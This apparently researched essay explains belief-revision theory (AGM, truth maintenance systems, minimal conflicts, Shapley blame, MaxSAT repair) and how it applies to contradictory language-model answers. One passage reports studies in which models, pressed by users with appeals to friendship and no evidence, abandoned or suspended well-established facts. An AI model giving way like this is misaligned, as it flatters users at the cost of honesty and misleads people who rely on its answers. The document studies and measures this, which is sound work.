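Suppose we believe that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two men are compatriots. If compatriots are people born in the same country, it follows that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then we learn that it is in Brazil. Someone who saw both birth certificates, but only heard from a stranger that the men were compatriots, would rank that last belief lowest, give it up, and conclude that John is from Portugal and Pedro from Brazil. Someone who guessed John's birthplace from his accent, but has good evidence for the other two beliefs, would instead give up the belief about John and conclude that both men are from Brazil. Both people have revised their beliefs rationally, but they disagree about where John was born, so at least one of them is wrong.

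If two beliefs tie for the lowest rank, both are given up, because the selection function treats giving up either one as equally good and keeps only the beliefs that remain under both options.

In an entrenchment ordering, if one sentence implies another, the implied sentence must be at least as entrenched. A conjunction must be exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Probabilities break the rule for conjunctions, since two independent beliefs with confidence 0.9 each have a conjunction with confidence 0.81. A model's confidence can therefore rank separate answers, but it is not an entrenchment ordering in the full sense.

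Confidence also differs from entrenchment. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) distinguishes how strongly someone holds a proposition from how much else would have to change if it were false. We can be almost as sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain as that 2 + 2 = 4, but far less would have to change if we were wrong about Madrid.

Almeida and Casals note that AGM gives little guidance on how to obtain the ordering from users, data or experts. This is the theory's main gap for anyone trying to find a wrong answer, because the choice of which belief to give up depends almost entirely on the ordering.

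### Is the smallest change the best one?

AGM's guiding idea is *minimal change*, which means giving up beliefs only when forced to, and as few as possible. For contraction, the *Recovery* postulate expresses this idea by requiring that removing a sentence and then adding it back restores every original belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to Recovery. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child at all. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for them was the novel. This happens because the original beliefs implied "if Cleopatra had a child, she had both a son and a daughter", and minimal change preserves that sentence,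 even though nobody would have written it down.

People don't seem to revise minimally either. In one experiment in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, a 2025 series of user studies, participants received an explanation of an inconsistency and described how they would change their beliefs. Of 413 valid responses, 85.5% changed more than necessary. That may be sensible, since an explanation of what went wrong can cast doubt on several beliefs at once. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, defends the postulates against real-life counterexamples by arguing that they describe rational revision and that people who depart from them are being irrational.

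A more serious objection is that minimal revision can fail to reach the truth even when another method could reach it. Aravanis cites mathematical work on agents that revise repeatedly as evidence comes in. In that work, minimal revision succeeds in some restricted settings, but two other policies, under suitable assumptions, eventually reach the truth whenever any method could. A small change is easier to justify than a large one when we know nothing else, but its size is poor evidence that it removed the error.

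### Basic and derived beliefs

In a belief set, every consequence of a belief counts as a belief in its own right. Anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* is also committed to "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*", which nobody would want to keep after giving up the first belief. A *belief base* avoids this by listing only the beliefs that a person holds independently. Other beliefs are derived from these and disappear when the beliefs that support them are given up.

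The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to. They held the same beliefs beforehand, so no one could have predicted this difference from a list of everything they believed.

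Belief bases also handle the Cleopatra example correctly. If the base contains only the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, the reader gives up both when they stop believing she had a child. The later report that she had a child then restores only that belief.

Bases have another advantage when answers contradict each other. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so there is only one inconsistent belief set, and it contains everything. A contradiction about sparrows and one about Cleopatra both produce that same set. An inconsistent base is still a particular list of sentences, and we can repair it by removing some of the more dispensable ones, which is called *consolidation*. One way is to find every minimal group of sentences that produces a contradiction and remove at least one sentence from each group.

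### When new information should lose

The success postulate requires every AGM revision to include the new sentence. In the sparrow example, the revisions all include "it has no feet" and differ only in which earlier beliefs they give up. Most readers would reject the new sentence instead, which AGM revision does not allow.

*Non-prioritized revision* does not guarantee that new information is accepted. In *semi-revision* of a belief base, we add the new sentence and then consolidate the base, removing sentences until it is consistent. The new sentence may be among those removed. *Screened revision*, which Makinson proposed in 1997, rejects any input that conflicts with a protected core of beliefs. *Credibility-limited revision* accepts an input only if it belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves the old beliefs unchanged. *Selective revision* can accept part of an input,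 as when we believe a witness about the accident but not about the colour of the car.

These methods restore the option of rejecting the new sentence, but they require information about which sentences are core or credible. That information again comes from outside logic. Researchers are still studying what form it can take, for example in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026).

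### Degrees of belief instead of deletion

AGM models full belief, so a sentence is either in the belief set or not. In the Bayesian account, a person has a degree of belief in each sentence, and new evidence raises some degrees and lowers others, so no sentence needs to be deleted. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats the Bayesian account as the gold standard for belief revision.

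The Bayesian calculation for the sparrow answers in the previous section lowered confidence in all three and discarded none. This avoids a choice that the evidence doesn't support, but a system eventually has to answer yes or no, and then the contradiction can return. If each answer had started with confidence 0.9, the same calculation would raise its chance of error from 10% to about 37%. Each would still be more likely right than wrong, so a system that asserts everything above 50% would assert all three and contradict itself again.

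Bayesian revision also depends on the probabilities held before the evidence arrived, which logic does not provide. Hase and colleagues imagine learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The two men might both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country. Bayes' theorem determines how to redistribute belief among these possibilities given the prior probabilities, but two people with different priors can rationally reach different conclusions.

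### What carries over to model answers

There is usually no natural reason to treat one of several contradictory model answers as the new information. If we applied Success in the order we asked the questions, we would always keep the last answer, so the answer we kept about sparrows would depend on that order. Consolidation suits this situation better because it doesn't give the last answer priority.

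In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) based a repair method on minimal change but reversed the usual priority by favouring earlier answers over new ones. They gave models 390 case files, such as schedules with limited room capacity, and asked several related questions about each. The model had to say whether the file implied a statement, contradicted it or left it open. After each answer, a logic program checked that all the answers so far were compatible with the file and with one another. If they weren't, the model proposed a repair, with preference given to withdrawing as few earlier answers as possible.

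| DeepSeek-R1 | Answers correct | Sets of answers that are consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 86% | 63% |
| Checking and repair | 85% | 94% |

Repair removed most of the contradictions, but majority voting, which ignores links between questions, got slightly more answers right. Letting the method withdraw earlier answers as well as the latest one raised accuracy from 80% to 81%, averaged over five models. The setting was easier than most because the method could treat the case file as true, and general knowledge questions come with no such file.

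Model answers also lack logical closure. A model may accept "a sparrow is a bird" and "birds have feet" without accepting that a sparrow has feet. Its answers therefore resemble a belief base, but we don't know which ones are basic. Abe and Bob would give the same answers to direct questions about the party and Ms Smith, and two models might also give the same answers but revise them differently. The truth maintenance systems of the 1970s dealt with this by recording the reason for each belief, but a list of answers doesn't include those reasons.

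*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the more basic doubt of whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. Their training text is incoherent, and the probabilities they give to words are not degrees of belief in propositions. Even if the norms don't apply, someone who relies on two contradictory answers will be misled by at least one of them.

Hase and colleagues raise several other difficulties. A model trained on the writing of many people may be simulating different authors in different contexts, in which case its conflicting answers don't belong to a single set of beliefs. Training for truthful and consistent answers counteracts this, though nobody knows how much. A model's token probabilities are also separate from the confidence it states, so a researcher who wants to change how sure the model is may adjust the wrong one. A bare statement such as "The Space Needle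 is in London" also lacks the source or context that people use to decide whether to believe it.

They also tested *model editing*, which changes a model's internal weights to give it a new fact. They trained a small model of 83 million parameters on an artificial world in which facts were related, so that where people studied, for instance, affected their likely occupation. They used a Bayesian calculation to determine the correct beliefs after each edit. The edited model always gave the new fact when asked for it directly, but when the edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the model was right only 1% of the time. For example, after the researchers changed where a writer had studied, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the change. A larger model might do better, but correcting the answer we think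 is wrong does not guarantee that the model will correct related answers.

### Do language models revise as the theory prescribes?

Changing the premises in a prompt is a more direct test, because the model only has to reason from the text it is given. In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) gave about 30 models premises such as "If she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to finish", which imply that she will study late in the library. They then added another premise. Adding "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library" should make that conclusion uncertain, since the library might close, but adding a similar sentence about having textbooks to read should not change it. Models that were good at withdrawing conclusions often withdrew them when the new premise gave no reason to.

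The expected answers in this test come from common sense and don't follow from AGM. The sentence about the library staying open doesn't strictly contradict anything, so a model that followed AGM's Vacuity postulate would keep the conclusion that she will study late, and could fail the test as a result.

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) avoided some of this ambiguity by making small edits with known logical effects. On 30 problems, Qwen3-1.7B answered 67% correctly before the edit and 47% after it. It was always right when the edit added support for the statement in question, and always wrong when the edit removed the support or introduced a fact that defeated it. Phi-4-mini scored 95% before and 85% after on a separate set of 20 problems, but it sometimes changed answers that should have stayed the same. Because the models and problem sets were small, the results show what kinds of error to look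 for but not how common they are in current frontier models.

Tests of models against the Bayesian standard have had mixed results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared how models in five families changed their probabilities with the changes the theorem prescribes, and found a closer match in larger and more capable models. But *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models violated the *martingale property*, which requires a current prediction to equal the average of the predictions one expects to make later. For example, if a forecaster gives a coin a 60% chance of heads but expects to say 70% after seeing a few more tosses, they should already say 70%.

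Sokol and colleagues tested whether models protect well-established facts. They pressed 16 models in conversation to abandon five such facts, from arithmetic to geography. They appealed to friendship, for instance, or to general doubts about knowledge, but gave no evidence against the facts. Some newer models held out longer than their predecessors, but the researchers still found conversations in which models reversed or suspended their commitment to these facts. They also summarise an earlier study by Kim and Thorne, in which models sometimes protected central facts but often treated all claims as equally open to revision.

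Whether a model fails by giving way to a user depends on the theory. If the user's claim is the new information, the Success postulate requires the model to accept it, however absurd it is. Only a non-prioritized theory allows the model to refuse, and the model can refuse reliably only if something marks the fact as worth protecting.

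## How can a contradiction be traced to the answers that cause it?

A program that records the reason for each belief can trace a contradiction back to the beliefs that caused it. The computer scientist Jon Doyle published the design of such a program, the *truth maintenance system*, in 1979. Later methods find the conflicting statements without recorded reasons, by testing different sets of statements for consistency.

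### Doyle's truth maintenance system

The system works alongside a second program that draws conclusions and reports each one with its justification. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) describes a justification as two lists, one of beliefs that must be held and one of beliefs that must not be held. A belief is *in* when at least one of its justifications is satisfied, and otherwise it is *out*. An out belief only lacks support at the moment, so a statement and its negation can both be out.

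The list of beliefs that must not be held lets the system accept things by default. For example, it might accept every answer from a model unless it has a reason to think the answer is mistaken. A belief that currently depends on there being no objection is called an *assumption*.

Suppose the system accepts Macaw's three sparrow answers by default and draws two conclusions from them:

| Belief | Justification | Before | After |
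|---|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird | No reason to doubt this answer | in | in |
| Birds have feet | No reason to doubt this answer | in | in |
| A sparrow has feet | It is a bird, and birds have feet | in | in |
| A sparrow has no feet | No reason to doubt this answer | in | **out** |
| A sparrow cannot perch | It has no feet | in | **out** |

The system now contains both "a sparrow has feet" and "a sparrow has no feet". It follows the justifications back to Macaw's three answers, which are the assumptions behind the contradiction. It picks one to reject, here "a sparrow has no feet", and adds a reason to doubt it. That answer loses its support, and so does the conclusion that a sparrow cannot perch.

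The new reason for rejecting "a sparrow has no feet" depends on the two other assumptions. If the system later retracts "a sparrow is a bird", that reason no longer holds, and the system restores both the rejected answer and the conclusion about perching.

Tracing narrows the search to the beliefs that contributed to the contradiction. Simpler search programs of the time went back to their most recent choice, even if it had nothing to do with the problem. But the choice of which remaining assumption to reject is arbitrary. All three sparrow answers have the same kind of justification, and the system could just as well have rejected "a sparrow is a bird" and kept the belief that sparrows cannot perch. An entrenchment ranking would determine which assumption to reject, but the justifications don't contain one. Almeida and Casals observe that the systems of this period were practical to run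 but lacked a theory that could ensure rational behaviour.

### Keeping every possibility open

De Kleer encountered the problem while working on faulty electronic circuits. A troubleshooting program assumes that each component works and predicts what the instruments should show. If a measurement contradicts a prediction, at least one of the components used in that prediction must be faulty. An engineer wants to compare the possible faults, but Doyle's system holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer also objected that the system rules out too much when it finds a contradiction. If A and B contradict each other, we should avoid conclusions that depend on both, but we can still work out what follows from each alone.

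De Kleer's assumption-based system gives each belief a *label* that lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which the belief follows. When a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system stores it as a *nogood*. It keeps only the smallest nogoods, since any larger set that contains one is also inconsistent.

One of de Kleer's examples shows how the system calculates a label. The equation x + y = 1 follows from the assumptions {A, B} and also from {B, C, D}. The equation x = 1 follows from {A, C} and also from {D, E}. Together the equations imply y = 0, so the system combines each set for one equation with each set for the other:

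| Combined set | Result |
|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | kept |
| {A, B, D, E} | removed, because it contains the known nogood {A, B, E} |
| {A, B, C, D} | removed, because {A, B, C} is already enough |
| {B, C, D, E} | kept |

The label for y = 0 is therefore {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}. If the system later finds that A, B and C are inconsistent, it deletes that set from the label and keeps the other.

For the sparrow, the system stores Macaw's three answers together as a nogood, without choosing which one is wrong. Any two of the answers are still consistent, and the system can report what follows from each pair. The system avoids making an arbitrary choice, but whoever has to act on the answers must still make one. In a circuit, an engineer can take another measurement, and de Kleer's earlier troubleshooting program looked for the one that would reveal most about the untested components. The equivalent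 in this example is to observe a sparrow.

Keeping every possibility open can take a lot of computation, because a thousand assumptions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. De Kleer argued that the system could handle a thousand assumptions, since most contradictions involve only a few of them and each small nogood rules out a huge number of larger sets. But labels can also grow exponentially, as *CATMS* (1991) points out.

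Both systems rely on justifications, which a list of model answers lacks. A system with a memory could record justifications as it goes. Without them, the only way to find a conflict is to test sets of answers for consistency.

### Minimal conflicts and hitting sets

A *minimal conflict* is a set of statements that cannot all be true, although removing any one of them leaves a consistent set. De Kleer's smallest nogoods are minimal conflicts between assumptions. Suppose a model asserts four things about whales:

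- **A:** Whales spend their whole lives in water.
- **B:** No mammal spends its whole life in water.
- **C:** Whales are mammals.
- **D:** Whales are fish, not mammals.

The minimal conflicts are {A, B, C} and {C, D}. A *hitting set* contains at least one member of every minimal conflict, so removing all its answers restores consistency. The smallest hitting set is {C}, because C ("whales are mammals") belongs to both conflicts. {A, D} and {B, D} are also hitting sets, and both answers in each are needed to cover the two conflicts.

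The smallest repair is to delete C, but C is true, and deleting it leaves a consistent set of statements in which whales are fish. Whales are mammals that spend their whole lives in water. The false statements are B and D, so the correct repair deletes both.

### Dividing the blame

A hitting set either includes a statement or leaves it out. Hunter and Konieczny (2008), in *Measuring Inconsistency through Minimal Inconsistent Sets*, give each statement a share of the blame instead. Each minimal conflict carries one unit of blame, divided equally among its members:

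blame(s) = sum of 1/|M| over all minimal conflicts M that contain s

Here |M| is the number of statements in the conflict. C gets 1/3 from {A, B, C} and 1/2 from {C, D}, which makes 5/6. D gets 1/2, and A and B get 1/3 each. The shares add up to 2, the number of conflicts.

Hunter and Konieczny proved that this formula is a case of the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each contributes. Here, a statement's value is the average number of conflicts it completes when the four statements are added to an empty list in random order. C completes {A, B, C} in 8 of the 24 possible orders and {C, D} in 12, so its average is 20/24, or 5/6 again.

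Simpler measures have faults. One blames a statement only if removing it would make the whole set consistent. C would then get all the blame and D none, although D is involved in a contradiction. *On the Measure of Conflicts* (Hunter and Konieczny, 2010) rejects this measure for that reason. Another measure counts the conflicts each statement belongs to but ignores their size. Suppose someone believes that each ticket in a lottery will lose, and also that one ticket will win. These beliefs form a single minimal conflict, so each belief gets a count of one whether there are three tickets or a million. Under the Shapley formula, each belief gets 1/4 of a unit with three tickets and about a millionth with a million.

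Calculating the shares requires a list of all the minimal conflicts, which can be very long. Martínez-Naredo, Mencía and colleagues work from partial lists in *Shapley-Shubik Attribution from Minimal Subsets*. They use a related index in which only the statement that first makes the set inconsistent gets any blame. For the whale statements, this index is 7/12 for C, 1/4 for D and 1/12 each for A and B, so the order stays the same.

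### When the blamed statement is true

The blame formula measures how much a statement contributes to the inconsistency, not how likely it is to be false. *Decomposing Inconsistencies* uses a set of formulas with the same pattern as the whale statements, and treats it as intuitive that the formula in C's position contributes more than one in A's or B's. C does contribute more, but it could still be true. Ribeiro (2021) notes that an agent could use such values as preferences about its beliefs, with the most heavily blamed formulas the least preferred. An agent that did this with the whale statements would give up C first.

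The shares are still some evidence of error. Suppose that each statement had a 10% chance of being wrong before anyone noticed the conflicts, and that errors are independent. Either C is wrong, or C is right and D is wrong together with A or B. A single error is more likely than two, so C becomes the main suspect:

| Statement | Actually | Share of blame | Chance of error if all started at 10% | Chance of error if C started at 1% |
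|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Whales spend their whole lives in water | true | 1/3 | 16% | 38% |
| B: No mammal spends its whole life in water | false | 1/3 | 16% | 38% |
| C: Whales are mammals | true | 5/6 | 85% | 35% |
| D: Whales are fish, not mammals | false | 1/2 | 23% | 69% |

If C starts with only a 1% chance of error, D becomes the answer most likely to be wrong, even though the conflicts and the shares of blame have not changed. A solver can account for such differences by giving some statements a larger penalty for rejection than others. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so it underestimates the probability of two errors that share a cause. For example, a model that treats whales as big fish is likely to get both B and D wrong.

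Logic alone can show which statement is false only when a minimal conflict has a single member, which means that the statement contradicts itself. Logic gives no reason to suspect a statement that belongs to no conflict, but that statement may still be false.

### QXR: letting a language model find the conflicts

Solvers can find minimal conflicts quickly when the statements are in a formal language, but ordinary sentences first have to be translated. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, avoid the translation by using a language model to judge whether a set of sentences is consistent. Their method, QXR, works in rounds:

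1. The program asks the judge whether all the claims can be true together, and stops if the answer is yes.
2. If the answer is no, an algorithm called QuickXplain finds one minimal conflict by asking the judge about smaller sets.
3. The program deletes a hitting set for the conflicts found in that round. It chooses greedily, starting with the claim that belongs to the most conflicts.
4. It returns to step 1 with the remaining claims.

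QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, repeatedly splits the claims in half. With the whale statements, it might first split them into {A, B} and {C, D}. The judge finds {C, D} inconsistent by itself, so the algorithm discards A and B. It then checks C and D separately and, because each is consistent, returns {C, D} as a minimal conflict.

Testing each half separately would miss a conflict, such as {A, B, C}, that is split across both halves. QuickXplain therefore keeps one half in place while it shrinks the other. For example, it might keep C, find that A and B are both needed for a contradiction, and then check whether C is needed too. If the judge makes no mistakes, the number of questions needed to find a conflict of k claims among N is roughly proportional to k × log N.

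If the program checks several overlapping groups of claims, it can find several conflicts in one round. Given both whale conflicts, the greedy rule would delete C, because C appears in both. But He and colleagues normally checked the whole collection as one group, which yields one conflict per round. Deleting any claim in that conflict resolves it, so a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which one to delete. If the program deletes C from {C, D}, the repair ends, and the remaining claims imply that whales are fish. If it deletes D, the next round finds {A, B, C}, and only one of the three possible deletions gives the right result.

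### Why checking pairs is not enough

Many systems look for contradictions by comparing claims two at a time. This finds the contradiction in {C, D} but misses the one in {A, B, C}, where every pair is consistent. He and colleagues prove that pairwise comparison can also miss much larger conflicts. Suppose five people each stay in one of four rooms, and for each pair there is a claim that the two are in different rooms. Any nine of these ten claims can be true together, but all ten cannot.

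Comparing every pair of claims also takes many questions, 435 for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100. But a judge that reads all the claims at once may miss a conflict that depends on a long chain of them.

### What QXR preserved

He and colleagues tested QXR on collections of about 30 claims. They made two sets of collections from the fact-checking datasets VitaminC and FEVER by mixing compatible claims with contradictory ones. A third test used RAMDocs, a collection of search results with conflicting answers. For comparison, they gave the same models all the claims in one prompt and asked for the largest consistent subset.

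*Recall* is the share of the claims in a correct repair that the method kept, and *precision* is the share of the kept claims that belong to that repair. These are some of the results:

| Test and judge | Single prompt: precision | Single prompt: recall | QXR: precision | QXR: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC, Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 57.4% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| VitaminC, DeepSeek-R1 | 98.0% | 73.0% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
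| FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.5% | 98.4% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| FEVER, DeepSeek-R1 | 98.9% | 82.1% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| RAMDocs, Qwen2.5 32B | 85.2% | 83.9% | 85.4% | 99.8% |
| RAMDocs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 81.4% | 88.7% | 85.4% |

With a single prompt, the models usually detected a problem but deleted far too much. On VitaminC, QXR's recall was at least 95.7% with all seven judges, while recall with the single prompt ranged from 57.4% to 92.6%. However, Claude Opus 4.6 did better on FEVER with the single prompt than with QXR. On RAMDocs, QXR improved recall for all five judges but lowered precision for three.

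High recall means little by itself, because a program that deletes nothing has a recall of 100%. On VitaminC, where an average collection has 28 claims and needs about four deletions, such a program would also have a precision of about 86%. QXR's precision there was between 93.8% and 98.5%, so it removed most of the contradictions. But all the contradictions planted in VitaminC were between two claims, so this test doesn't show how well QXR finds the larger conflicts that pairwise checks miss.

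The scores also don't show whether QXR removed the false claims. A collection usually has several minimum repairs, and the researchers compared each result with the one it matched best. In VitaminC, each planted contradiction consists of one claim that the evidence supports and one that it refutes, and deleting either counts as correct. With four such pairs there are 16 minimum repairs, and only one removes all four refuted claims. A program that kept every refuted claim and deleted every supported one would get a perfect score.

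This scoring can even penalise a correct repair. The only minimum repair of the whale statements deletes C, so a person who correctly deleted B and D would score 50% for precision and 33% for recall. The scoring tracks truth better on FEVER, because one refuted claim may conflict with several sets of evidence, and deleting that claim can then be the only minimum repair. The scoring suits the researchers' aim of keeping as much consistent information as possible, but they warn that consistency does not guarantee truth and that automatic deletion may suppress valid minority evidence.

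### Showing the model its own conflicts

A program can show the model the conflict and ask it to reconsider, instead of deleting a statement. Salla and colleagues did this in their case-file tests, where each file came with about five related questions. The model translated each answer into a logical formula that a solver could check, and it answered "unknown" when the file did not settle whether a statement was true.

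When the formulas were inconsistent, the solver returned an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of them that was inconsistent on its own. A core need not be minimal, but it is usually much smaller than the whole set. The program gave the model the case file, the current question and the answers in the core, and the model proposed a revision. If two attempts failed, the answer became "unknown".

In one example, a model answered that two meetings could overlap and that the room stayed within capacity, although an overlap would have put too many people in the room. The solver detected the conflict, and the model changed its answer about the overlap to "unknown".

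The researchers measured separately how much it helped to show the model the conflict. These are averages over five models:

| Method | Answers correct | Bundles consistent |
|---|---|---|
| No solver | 77% | 52% |
| Solver check, with conflicting answers changed to "unknown" | 78% | 84% |
| Model tries again without seeing the core | 79% | 88% |
| Model tries again with the core | 81% | 91% |

Most of the gain in consistency came from the check. Showing the model which answers conflicted raised consistency by three points and accuracy by two, compared with just asking it to try again.

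Majority voting got slightly more of DeepSeek-R1's answers right than checking and repair did, but left many more contradictions. It also took 2.75 times as long as answering directly, while checking and repair took 1.55 times as long.

"Unknown" gives the solver no formula to check, so a model that always gave this answer would never contradict itself. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, and conclude that the gains didn't come from avoiding the questions. This is hard to reconcile with a separate comparison of theirs, in which checking without repair made another 30% of DeepSeek-R1's bundles consistent. If it did so by changing at least one of about five answers in each of those bundles to "unknown", the share of such answers should have risen by about six percentage points, but it rose by only one.

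Treating the case file as true also makes conflicts smaller. If a file stated that whales spend their whole lives in water and that no mammal does, the conflict {A, B, C} would shrink to C alone, and the solver could reject C without guessing. The result would match the file, though it would be wrong about real whales. When several answers remain in a conflict, the model can reread the file to check which of them the file supports. Without a trusted file, showing a model its conflicting answers gives it a reason to reconsider but no new evidence about which one is wrong.

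## How does a solver decide which answers to overturn?

If every deletion carries the same penalty, the smallest repair of the four whale statements deletes a true one, that whales are mammals. He and colleagues suggest giving each statement its own penalty, so that a repair can keep the more certain ones, but leave this as an extension of QXR. Other researchers had already used penalties to repair the answers of language models. Their systems assign a penalty to rejecting each answer and breaking each rule, then use a *weighted MaxSAT* solver to find the repair with the lowest total penalty.

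### Answers and rules as costs

MaxSAT is short for "maximum satisfiability". An ordinary satisfiability solver, like the one Salla and colleagues used, determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. A weighted MaxSAT solver handles constraints that may conflict, each with a numerical weight. It assigns true or false to every statement so that the total weight of the broken constraints is as small as possible.

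Each constraint must be written for the solver as a *clause*, a list of alternatives of which at least one must be true. The rule behind the sparrow contradiction becomes "a sparrow is not a bird, or birds do not have feet, or a sparrow has feet". Only Macaw's combination of answers makes all three alternatives false.

Macaw's answers also become clauses, with one alternative each. Suppose its confidences are again 0.9 that a sparrow is a bird, 0.95 that birds have feet and 0.6 that a sparrow has no feet. Rejecting an answer costs as much as its confidence, and breaking the rule costs 0.8. The eight possible combinations then have these costs:

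| A sparrow is a bird | Birds have feet | A sparrow has feet | What it breaks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | **yes** | third answer | **0.60** |
| yes | yes | no | the rule | 0.80 |
| **no** | yes | no | first answer | 0.90 |
| yes | **no** | no | second answer | 0.95 |
| **no** | yes | **yes** | first and third answers | 1.50 |
| yes | **no** | **yes** | second and third answers | 1.55 |
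| **no** | **no** | no | first and second answers | 1.85 |
| **no** | **no** | **yes** | all three answers | 2.45 |

The combination with the lowest penalty, 0.6, overturns the denial of feet. Macaw's original answers have the second lowest, 0.8. If the denial had a confidence of 0.85, overturning it would carry a penalty of 0.85, and the solver would keep the original answers despite the contradiction. A solver with soft rules can therefore return answers that still contradict each other. Making the rule hard prevents this, but also forces the solver to overturn an answer when the rule itself is wrong, as "birds fly" is for penguins.

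Formal definitions, such as those in *Introducing Clause Cuts* (2025) and *Integer Linear Programming Preprocessing for Maximum Satisfiability* (2025), use whole-number penalties, so a program might enter 0.9 as 90. Multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change the result, but multiplying only the penalties for overturning answers can. If we double those, the penalty for overturning the denial of feet becomes 1.2 while the penalty for breaking the rule is still 0.8, so the contradiction stays. Confidences and rule weights have no common unit, so someone has to decide how to convert one into the other.

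Eight rows are easy to check by hand, but each additional statement doubles the number of rows, and 300 statements have more combinations than the observable universe has atoms. No known algorithm is guaranteed to be fast on every problem of this kind. In practice, solvers rule out huge groups of combinations at once and can often find the best one without listing the rest.

### Adding confidences or adding log-odds

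The choice of scale can also change which answer the solver rejects. Suppose a model gives the whale statements these confidences:

| Statement | Actually | Confidence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Whales spend their whole lives in water | true | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| B: No mammal spends its whole life in water | false | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| C: Whales are mammals | true | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| D: Whales are fish, not mammals | false | 0.60 | 0.41 |

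We make both conflicts, {A, B, C} and {C, D}, hard constraints. The two repairs with the lowest penalties are to reject C alone or to reject B and D together. If the penalty for rejecting an answer is its raw confidence, the penalty is 0.99 for C and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for B and D, so the solver rejects C and wrongly classifies whales as fish. If the penalty is the log-odds, it is 4.60 for C and 0.81 for B and D, so the solver rejects both false statements and keeps both true ones.

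Raw confidences understate the difference between a nearly certain answer and a barely favoured one. Since a confidence cannot exceed 1, any two answers with confidences above 0.5 together outweigh any single answer. With log-odds, it takes twelve answers at 0.6 to outweigh one at 0.99.

A solver that adds up raw confidences as penalties for overturning answers treats a near-certainty and a weak guess as almost equally reliable. If those penalties are read as log-odds, 0.99 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and 0.6 to 65%. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) defines probabilities from penalties this way, but first rescales its model's scores, which tend to lie close to 0 or 1.

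Log-odds grow quickly near certainty, so a small change in an overconfident model's scores can decide a case. Confidence of 0.99 gives 4.60, while 0.999 gives 6.91. Suppose the model's answers at 0.99 are right only two times in three, while its answers at 0.6 are right 60% of the time. The correct log-odds for C would then be 0.69, less than the 0.81 for B and D together, and rejecting C would be the better choice. A solver that trusted the 0.99 would keep C, which is correct in the whale example but would be wrong in most similar cases.

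### When the cheapest answers are the most probable

With log-odds as costs, the solver's result has an exact meaning under certain conditions. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques*, describe the equivalence for image classifiers and similar systems, which give each label a probability and must obey rules about which labels can occur together. The same argument applies to yes-or-no answers:

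1. If the errors are independent, the probability of a whole set of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. The chance that all of a model's answers are right is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ and so on.
2. Flipping an answer replaces its p in this product with 1 − p, which divides the total by p/(1 − p), the odds of that answer.
3. Each flip therefore lowers the logarithm of the probability by the log-odds of the flipped answer.
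4. The consistent set with the smallest total of flipped log-odds is therefore the consistent set with the highest probability.

For the whales, rejecting B and D gives 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.143, and rejecting only C gives 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.003. The first repair, which is correct, is 44 times as probable.

The argument holds only if the confidences are calibrated, the errors are independent and the rules are always true. If two answers come from one misconception, for example, adding their log-odds counts the same evidence twice. A rule with exceptions needs its own probability, and the penalty for breaking it should then depend on how often exceptions occur. Mitchell and colleagues multiply the odds p/(1 − p) of ConCoRD's answers, which is equivalent to adding their log-odds.

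Even when all the conditions hold, the most probable set of answers may not be very probable. If the sparrow rule is hard, the solver's choice (a sparrow is a bird, birds have feet and a sparrow has feet) has a 70% chance of being entirely right. The single claim that a sparrow has feet has a higher chance, the 82% calculated earlier, because it is also true in some of the less likely combinations. Calculating that figure requires adding up the probabilities of all the consistent combinations, which Ledaguenel and colleagues treat as a separate problem from finding the most probable one. A MaxSAT solver normally returns only its best combination, so anyone who wants to know whether the verdict was close has to ask for the runner-up as well.

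### BeliefBank's memory and rules

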